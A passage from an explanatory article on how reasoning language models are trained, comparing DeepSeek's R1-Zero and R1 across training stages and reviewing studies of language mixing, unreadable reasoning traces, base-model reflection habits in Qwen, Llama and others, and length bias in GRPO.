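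DeepSeek also gave performance as a reason in the original version of the R1 report. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the report's claim that, with cold-start data designed around human preferences, DeepSeek saw "better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero". The scores for the separate stages support this claim for some tasks and contradict it for others.

### Scores at each stage

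| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
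| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Dev1, which had seen only the cold-start demonstrations, scored 59.0% on AIME. It scored lower than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Even so, R1-Zero started training at 15.6%, so a few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 updates. The examples contain too little text to teach much new mathematics. They probably taught the model to use what it already knew by writing at length, checking its work and trying again, which fits the elicitation view. Some of the gain may also have come from presenting answers properly, which a base model often fails to do.

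Dev1 is not a fair comparison for R1-Zero, though, because it had no reinforcement learning. Dev2 had both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. It scored 3.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME, a difference of about one problem in 30, and 14.2 points below it on CNMO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Dev2 scored 13.5 points higher than R1-Zero, and it solved 30.4% of the hardest problems, compared with R1-Zero's 17.1%. Dev2 also scored 25.4 points higher on following instructions, but Dev1 already had nearly all of that lead.

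The programming result is surprising because even Dev1 beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench, although it had learned largely from R1-Zero's own traces. Dev1 may have done better because it copied only successful attempts. The demonstrations may also have added useful new material, since DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming contest problems for the cold-start data and built new test cases for them. The benefit did not extend to all programming, as Dev1 scored 6.7% on the code-editing test Aider-Polyglot, compared with 12.2% for R1-Zero.

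### Why this is not a clean test of demonstrations

Besides their starting points, Dev2 and R1-Zero differed in their rewards and length limits. Only Dev2 had the language reward, which DeepSeek found could slightly lower performance. Dev2 also kept the original limit of 32,768 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was doubled late in training, which raised its accuracy.

Dev2 probably trained for less time as well. DeepSeek's training details omit the number of updates for this stage but list 41,000 GPU hours for training R1, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. If the R1 figure covers both reinforcement learning stages, Dev2 used well under half as much computation as R1-Zero.

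These differences probably all held Dev2 back. It is therefore unclear how much of its deficit in mathematics, if any, came from the demonstrations, and its lead in programming may understate how much the extra material helped. But Dev2 also had an advantage, because its reinforcement learning built on R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, which had produced the traces Dev2 copied.

DeepSeek originally left out human solutions out of concern that they would restrict the model's exploration. The table doesn't show whether they do, because people wrote so little of the reasoning in the demonstrations. A fair test would still need two runs that differ only in whether they start from solutions people worked out themselves.

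Dev3 is better evidence about imitation in general. It was not itself trained with reinforcement learning, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME and beat Dev2, the model that had written most of its reasoning examples. A model can outperform the one it imitates because it copies only that model's successful attempts. Imitation therefore did not prevent strong reasoning when the examples came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

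The demonstrations did not help on every benchmark. Even after another round of reinforcement learning, the finished R1 scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA Diamond.

### Why the traces mixed languages

DeepSeek's explanation for R1-Zero's habit of switching between English and Chinese is that the base model learned mostly from text in these two languages, and that the reward ignored which one R1-Zero used. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

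$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

The language-consistency reward is a strong incentive because DeepSeek added it directly to the reward for a correct answer, and each is worth at most 1. A correct solution written entirely in the wrong language therefore scores the same as a wrong solution written entirely in the right one. The incentive remains even when a problem has become easy. If all 16 attempts are correct but one has 5% of its words in the wrong language, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87. A single wrong answer among 15 correct ones would get the same penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, however small it is.

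To measure the cost of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores were slightly lower. The model had already learned from the R1 cold-start data, which DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed languages, so demonstrations alone did not prevent the mixing.

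A language reward may not always reduce accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy lost its language consistency completely, and a language reward restored it without making the model less accurate.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured language mixing in a family of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, using MATH problems in Chinese and English. On Chinese problems, the base model switched languages in 14.8% of its answers, the instruction-tuned version in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained with verifiable rewards, in 77.4%. QwQ-32B-Preview almost never switched on English problems. In a smaller model, mixing increased during reinforcement learning. Within a group of attempts, the mixed ones were more often correct, so GRPO reinforced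 mixing along with everything else in them.

Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would lead one to expect. They suggest that their test method may be responsible, because they always took the model's most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek samples at random. So it is unclear how often R1-Zero mixed languages in normal use.

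### Is mixed or unreadable text a new way of reasoning?

Language mixing might be useful. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English in answer to Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH but rose on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. The drop on MATH may exaggerate the value of mixing, because blocking words that a model is about to write can itself disrupt its reasoning. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict which language switches would help, and used it to guide the model. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points, which is better evidence that at least some switches are useful.

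The model's switches between languages resemble those of bilingual people, who also borrow the shorter or more precise word. It wrote "undefined" in English, which takes one token where the Chinese equivalents take two, and used English for terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, though it often still failed.

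*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more common on harder questions. This suggests that models tend to switch to the languages they handle best. In these studies, reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a habit that the base model could have learned from human text, with little sign of a new method of reasoning.

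Text that people cannot read at all would be a stronger sign of something new, especially if it helped the model. A researcher writing as Jozdien had reported many such traces from R1. In the LessWrong forum post *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist repeated Jozdien's experiment with a different company hosting the model. R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer choices, and GPT-4o graded how hard each trace was to read.

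| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions that originally produced the worst traces, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Both hosts were supposed to be running the same model, so the gibberish most likely came from a faulty set-up at the first host. Jozdien agreed that bad set-ups had contaminated the results, but added that unreadable text could still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help it more, which the new run did not test.

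Strange wording also appears in OpenAI's o3. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, another LessWrong post, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is a more efficient language, since an efficient language would have little reason to repeat a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying humanlike. GRPO would allow the same drift, since it reinforces the useless parts of a successful attempt along with the useful ones. A strange phrase can therefore spread through training without helping the model, so its presence is not evidence that it has a function.

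### ARC Prize's case against demonstrations

ARC Prize tested R1-Zero independently and saw little or no incoherence in its answers (*An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1*, 2025). The test, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles designed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 about 15%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning traces. Ring-Zero, a later and larger model trained by zero RL, also wrote readable, though slangy, traces.

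ARC Prize concluded that models can learn to reason accurately and readably without demonstrations where answers are easy to check, but need demonstrations to extend reasoning to other areas. It considered R1-Zero more important than R1 because its method can keep improving without people having to write examples.

The near-tie is weaker support than it seems. Both models failed about 85% of the puzzles, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference between them. R1 also used about 6,000 tokens per puzzle and R1-Zero about 11,000, so R1's extra training may have made its reasoning shorter without making it much more accurate. And ARC Prize treated demonstrations as the work of human experts, but most of R1's first demonstrations came from R1-Zero, so the comparison was between a model that learned by trial and error and one that built on the results.

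Reinforcement learning can improve a model at tasks without checkable answers if something else can score its attempts. The largest improvement in R1's open-ended answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%, came in the final stage, when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with models trained to judge its answers. Demonstrations also helped, and the first few thousand raised the instruction-following score from R1-Zero's 46.6% to 71.7%.

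ARC Prize also suggested that R1-Zero could develop its own internal language through training. The traces in ARC Prize's test looked ordinary, so they provide little support for this.

### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek also compared demonstrations with zero RL on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with zero RL for more than 10,000 updates and another to imitate the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without any reinforcement learning.

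| Test | Zero RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model was better on every test. A distilled model with only 7 billion parameters also scored higher on AIME (55.5%) than the 32-billion-parameter model trained by zero RL, but the smaller model started from a base model specialised in mathematics and scored lower on science and programming.

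Part of the reason is that a demonstration contains much more information than a right-or-wrong reward. The zero RL run scored a little over 5 million attempts, whereas the 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly all showing the model what to write next. The examples also came from a far larger model, so the small one could learn from solutions to problems it would never have solved alone.

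This comparison is cleaner than the one between R1-Zero and Dev2 because both copies started from the same base model. At this size, what the model could find by itself limited its performance, and demonstrations raised that limit considerably. DeepSeek says that models trained on good outputs from a stronger model consistently beat those trained on human-written data, so human demonstrations might not have helped as much.

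Distillation also needs a teacher, and the best model in the chain must have learned to reason some other way. In R1's family, much of that ability came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the efficient choice for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek's later models still begin with demonstrations. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their outputs to train a single model. It then gave that model a further round of reinforcement learning.

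V3.2 also shows how a cold start can make reinforcement learning possible. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning and examples of tool use, but wanted the model to do both at once, so it combined them through prompts that described the desired behaviour. The model was unreliable at this at first, but succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an even larger role for imitation. Each specialist starts from the base model and learns from "high-quality, domain-specific data" before it goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek then uses more than ten specialists to teach one final model, by minimising

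$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that specialist. The student writes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. But instead of one score at the end, it gets a specialist's probabilities for every possible next token at each step, and training moves its own probabilities towards them. In V4, this method replaced the joint round of reinforcement learning that had completed V3.2's training.

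Other developers follow a similar order, training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds this order in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and summarises it as "imitation to establish form, reinforcement to push judgment". Its wide use suggests that developers found demonstrations worth including even after R1-Zero had shown that a model could learn to reason without them. It does not prove that models trained with zero RL reason less well, since companies also need models that are readable, follow instructions and handle tasks with no checkable answer.

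The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is also becoming less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company added data on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining. If that data includes records of agents completing tasks, the base model learns from demonstrations before fine-tuning begins, and skipping fine-tuning would no longer avoid them.

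## Qwen, Llama and other open base models: which reasoning habits came first

Reinforcement learning may have produced R1-Zero's habits of checking its work and trying other approaches, or its base model may already have had them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta let anyone download their base models, so other researchers could look for these habits. They found some checking and rethinking in nearly every base model they examined, and models that did more of it at the start often improved more with reinforcement learning. In a few models, though, the habits were almost absent at first and developed during training.

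### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six base models: DeepSeek-V3-Base, an older DeepSeek mathematics model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures (higher temperatures make the choice of tokens more random). To find self-reflection, they searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but left out "wait" because it often appeared in answers that contained no reflection. They also had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, and cross-checked the two methods because each made mistakes that the other could catch.

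DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero, already reflected on its reasoning fairly often. One answer contains "Aha! I can use this". In another, about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "awkward silence" as a stage direction, then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula. So the style of the "aha moment" existed before any reinforcement learning. The model also showed little sign of earlier training on questions and answers, since it was less likely than any of the other five models to answer when Liu and colleagues gave it a bare question.

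Spontaneous reflection can be much rarer. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports it in about 0.6% of cases for a pretrained model on MATH problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a model could correct itself when given its own wrong reasoning followed by the word "Wait," an ability the researchers observed throughout pretraining. Even a 0.6% rate may be enough for reinforcement learning to work with, since at that rate about 49 of every 8,192 attempts in R1-Zero's training would contain some reflection.

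Whether reflection makes answers more accurate is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues put the same questions to R1-Zero, which reflected more often than its base model. They took the questions that drew at least one reflective answer in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to write "let me recheck" when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may help during training by making the model explore more.

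### Qwen's unusual base models

Most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5, and Liu and colleagues found that these models do not behave like ordinary base models. Llama and the DeepSeek models answered more questions when the researchers used R1-Zero's template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without any template, and a template could make them much worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got these average scores on five mathematics tests:

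| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen base models on text that joins each question directly to its answer. If so, pretraining already included something close to supervised fine-tuning, and zero RL on Qwen relies more on demonstrations than its name suggests.

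The choice of prompt also affects how large the gains from reinforcement learning appear. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes an open replication that trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. The trained model beat DeepSeek's own zero RL model, built on the same base, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and GPQA Diamond, with a tenth of the training steps. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used the project's prompt and measured a rise on MATH-500 from 10.8% to 91.4%, or about 81 points. But Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, got 68.6% from the same base model with a different prompt, and from that starting point the gain is only about 23 points. Most of the 81-point gain seems to come from the base model's trouble with an unfamiliar prompt.

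Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different prompts. The starting scores differed widely, but with suitable training questions all three versions ended at around 40%. With Qwen's chat template, training on grade-school word problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. Such easy problems contain little that would help with contest mathematics, so the training probably strengthened abilities the model already had. Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are meaningless, which makes them a poor basis for general claims about zero RL.

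### The same training for Qwen and Llama

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two small base models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

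The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identically, using 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

To explain the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers. In the puzzle above, they might look like this:

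| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | "30 + 4 is 34, which is not 32." |
| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that is failing | "Adding won't work. Let me try multiplying." |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate step to aim for | "First, make 8 from 30, 25 and 3." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |

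Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen used all four reasoning habits more often than Llama. It also used them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size and still rarely backtracked. As Qwen's score rose during training, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so a count of explicit checks can miss some of the checking.

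This is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the missing behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using only certain behaviours, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of its solutions, a step they call priming. Five sets of solutions contained backtracking, alone, with one other behaviour or with all the others.

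After priming with examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When the examples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. Priming is supervised fine-tuning, so the primed Llama is not a case of zero RL. The demonstrations gave Llama an advantage like the one Qwen seems to have got from pretraining.

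### Why wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones

Priming might have helped for reasons unrelated to the four behaviours, such as teaching Llama to write more before answering. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with empty reasoning, and separately with meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples. Both versions ended at about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as Llama without priming. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the four behaviours after training on it.

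To test whether Llama had instead learned how to solve Countdown from Claude's correct solutions, the researchers made a set of examples that displayed all the behaviours but always ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well with these as with correct examples.

This control separates two things that a correct demonstration combines: a way of working and a successful solution. If Llama had needed the successful solutions, priming would be ordinary teaching by a stronger model. Wrong solutions worked equally well, so the benefit must have come from something both sets shared. This was most likely the habit of trying, checking and trying again, which reinforcement learning could then build on to reach correct answers. By the same logic, pretraining text could prepare a model for zero RL even if many of its solutions are wrong, provided it includes people checking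 and correcting their work.

The control doesn't rule out that Llama may have also learned arithmetic and how to keep track of the remaining numbers, since a solution that misses the target can still do both correctly. Errors are also easy to spot in Countdown, and wrong examples could do more damage in a subject that depends on facts.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to get the same effect through pretraining. They first checked 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. From one collection, OpenWebMath, they selected documents that contained the four behaviours and, as a control, documents that contained almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, giving two sets of 8.3 million tokens. They further pretrained one copy of Llama on each set, then trained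 both copies with reinforcement learning on Countdown. The copy pretrained on the four behaviours matched Qwen, while the control copy improved little.

These documents covered mathematics in general, so the benefit of priming probably did not depend on using Countdown puzzles as examples. But the researchers told Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first set. Llama therefore learned partly from reasoning written by a larger Qwen model, and less directly from human writing on the web.

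### Ten base models

Gandhi and colleagues suggested that a base model may need some of these behaviours before it can make good use of longer reasoning. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues tested a much wider range of models. They used GRPO to train ten base models: six from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Mistral AI, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Each model trained on about 8,000 school and contest problems suited to its ability, and the reward depended only on the final answer. GPT-4o then labelled the behaviours in the models' answers to Olympiad problems, with enumeration (working through every case) in place of backward chaining.

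Average scores on six mathematics tests rose for all ten models, and answers became longer for nine. The behaviours changed in very different ways:

| Base model | Average score before and after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Little; the behaviours were common from the start |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Little; the behaviours were common from the start |
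| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Subgoal setting rose 4- to 5-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Enumeration and verification rose 3- to 4-fold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Enumeration and verification rose 3- to 4-fold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | None; the behaviours stayed rare |

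Answer length is a poor guide to how a model reasons. The larger Qwen models wrote more without adopting new behaviours, and Mistral-7B's longer answers contained incoherent text in several languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 22 points although its answers did not get longer, possibly because it could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B show that a model can develop these behaviours without being primed. They do not contradict the Countdown experiment, since this Llama model was larger and was trained on easy problems with a simple prompt. A rate of "nearly 0%" also allows for the occasional success that reinforcement learning needs. A base model's existing habits seem to affect how easily training gets started more than they strictly limit what the model can produce.

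Whether training worked at all could also depend on how hard the problems were. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on hard problems, it rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on the hard problems and worst when trained on the easy ones. Penalising answers in the wrong format also hurt Llama-3.1-8B, because it punished many correct solutions.

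### Checking without the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues studied where the word "wait" comes from by measuring how often 120 versions of language models wrote it when solving MATH problems. Eighteen of the versions came from zero RL on base models that almost never used the word. Seventeen of those 18 still used it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, even though accuracy across the 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens.

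Training text introduced "wait" much more reliably. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from base models that didn't use the word, 13 used it often. OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training, hardly used it after the main part of pretraining but wrote it about four times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces. Zero RL then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. This suggests how R1-Zero's use of "wait" could have increased so sharply, since its base model already wrote the word occasionally and reinforcement learning can make a model use an existing word much more often.

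Both studies tested Mistral-Small-24B. Zeng and colleagues found that it learned to verify and backtrack, while Kou and colleagues found that the same trained model almost never wrote "wait". Both findings can be true because a model can backtrack without using that word. In one example, the model substitutes its solution into the original equation, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility". Zeng and colleagues also saw the labelled behaviours increase in DeepSeek-Math-7B while the reflective keywords on their list stayed rare.

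The origin of the word is therefore clearer than the origin of the behaviour. Keyword searches miss checks that a model expresses in other ways, but labelling by a language model has problems too. Kou and colleagues had a language model and human experts judge when a model revises its own answer, and found that the two sets of judgements could show opposite trends. The rise in Mistral's verification rate depends on GPT-4o's labels, so its exact size is uncertain.

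### When demonstrations hold a model back

Zeng and colleagues also ran something close to the comparison that was missing for R1-Zero. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-Small-24B for different lengths of time on about 15,000 short worked solutions to mathematics problems, then gave the copies and the plain base model the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned copies started with higher scores than the plain base model but ended with lower ones, and more fine-tuning made the final result worse. The fine-tuned copies also enumerated, verified and backtracked less.

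A second experiment used OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives each copy's best results after up to 100 rounds of reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning steps | Average of six tests | MATH-500 | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% | 70.6% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 69.4% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 44.6% | 65.2% | 92.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% | 59.0% | 90.3% |
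| 1,000 | 34.4% | 48.8% | 88.9% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% | 52.0% | 87.7% |

The damage was much greater on harder problems. This is some of the best evidence for DeepSeek's concern that demonstrations can restrict exploration, because the copies differed only in their fine-tuning.

However, it applies to short solutions that go straight to the answer, which give the model thousands of examples of not checking and not changing course. In the Countdown experiment, examples full of backtracking had the opposite effect, even when their answers were wrong. Zeng and colleagues suggested that demonstrations with long reasoning might avoid the problem, and DeepSeek started R1's training with demonstrations of that kind. The fine-tuned copies might also have caught up if reinforcement learning had continued past 100 rounds.

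### Preparing Llama for reinforcement learning

Countdown requires little more than arithmetic. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated why Llama also did badly on ordinary mathematics. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same GRPO training on MATH problems. Qwen's scores and the length of its correct answers rose steadily. Llama typically began with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most tests and got worse on grade-school problems.

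The researchers then tried to fix this by mid-training Llama on 20 billion tokens of different kinds of text before repeating the reinforcement learning. The quality of the text made a large difference. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to much better results, while FineMath-4plus, another such collection, helped only slightly and left Llama repeating itself. Adding long reasoning traces improved the results further but made reinforcement learning unstable. The researchers stabilized it by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages.

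They also found that base models with similar test scores can perform differently after reinforcement learning. Versions of Llama mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same beforehand, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterward.

Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion that included short worked solutions, long reasoning traces or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version with long traces matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind. Llama's difficulty therefore came from its training data, and further training on other data could largely remove it.

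None of these models went through supervised fine-tuning, but the best one's training data included several billion tokens of demonstrations. Long reasoning traces made up 30% of its last 20 billion training tokens, and half of that share came from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek models.

Llama matched Qwen at Countdown after training on 8.3 million tokens of suitable text, and at mathematics after 220 billion. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but Llama probably lacked mathematical knowledge as well as useful habits. A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the original Llama-3.2-3B from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical text and on questions with their answers, the same model reached 20.7%.

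### Does GRPO itself make answers longer?

Many researchers took R1-Zero's growing traces as a sign that it was learning to reason better. Liu and colleagues argued that part of this growth could come from the way GRPO averages over tokens. In its usual form, GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\right), \qquad S_i = A_i \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t}$$

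Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for a single token, and the formula leaves out clipping. Every token in an attempt gets a weight of roughly $A_i/|o_i|$. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, training discourages each token of the longer attempt only a tenth as strongly. Among correct attempts, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement per token. Dividing by length should therefore make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

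Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Accuracy was similar, but wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The bias therefore explains at most part of the growth, and because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

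In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did isolate the effect of dividing the loss by answer length, using a model with 104 billion parameters, and got what looks like the opposite result. Answers became much longer when they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, but stayed about the same length when they divided. They argue that a long correct answer has more influence on the update because it contains more tokens. They therefore left out the division at first to encourage long reasoning and restored it later to stop the growth. Without the division, answers kept getting longer even for easy questions that the model already solved.

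Later work supports parts of both accounts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when the loss was divided by length, as Liu and colleagues predicted. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that multiplying each answer's loss by its length in GSPO, a relative of GRPO, makes answers grow faster, in line with Ring-Zero.

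The two accounts are partly compatible because Liu and colleagues' argument is about the difference in length between correct and wrong answers, while Ring-Zero's result is about overall length. Suppose all of a model's answers are 1,000 tokens long and half are correct. If training shortens the correct answers to 800 tokens and lengthens the wrong ones to 1,200, the average is still 1,000 despite the bias.

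That still leaves the question of why removing the division restrained length in one experiment and increased it in the other. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, offer a possible answer. They showed that if every token in a group counts equally, the update is proportional to

$$\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-,$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong attempts, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average contributions per token. When correct attempts are longer, they dominate the update, and training favours length. When wrong attempts are longer, the update mostly discourages them, which should hold length down. Removing the division can therefore have either effect, depending on the model and the problems. Long answers may have been mostly failures for Liu and colleagues' small model and more often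 successes for the much larger Ring-Zero model. Neither study tested this explanation.

Answers grew in Liu and colleagues' experiment even with the division, so the flat length in Ring-Zero's test is not a general rule. Zeng and colleagues trained all ten of their models without the division, and nine still wrote longer answers, so answers can grow without the bias that Liu and colleagues identified.

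R1-Zero's own answers suggest that this bias was not the main cause there either. Liu and colleagues measured the average length of answers to their 500 MATH questions, in characters:

| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0-fold |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9-fold |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long. If dividing by length had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown much more than correct ones. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out answers that hit the length limit, and because R1-Zero failed on fewer questions than its base model. But among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones, so it can't explain why they grew so much.

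## Random rewards and leaked test questions

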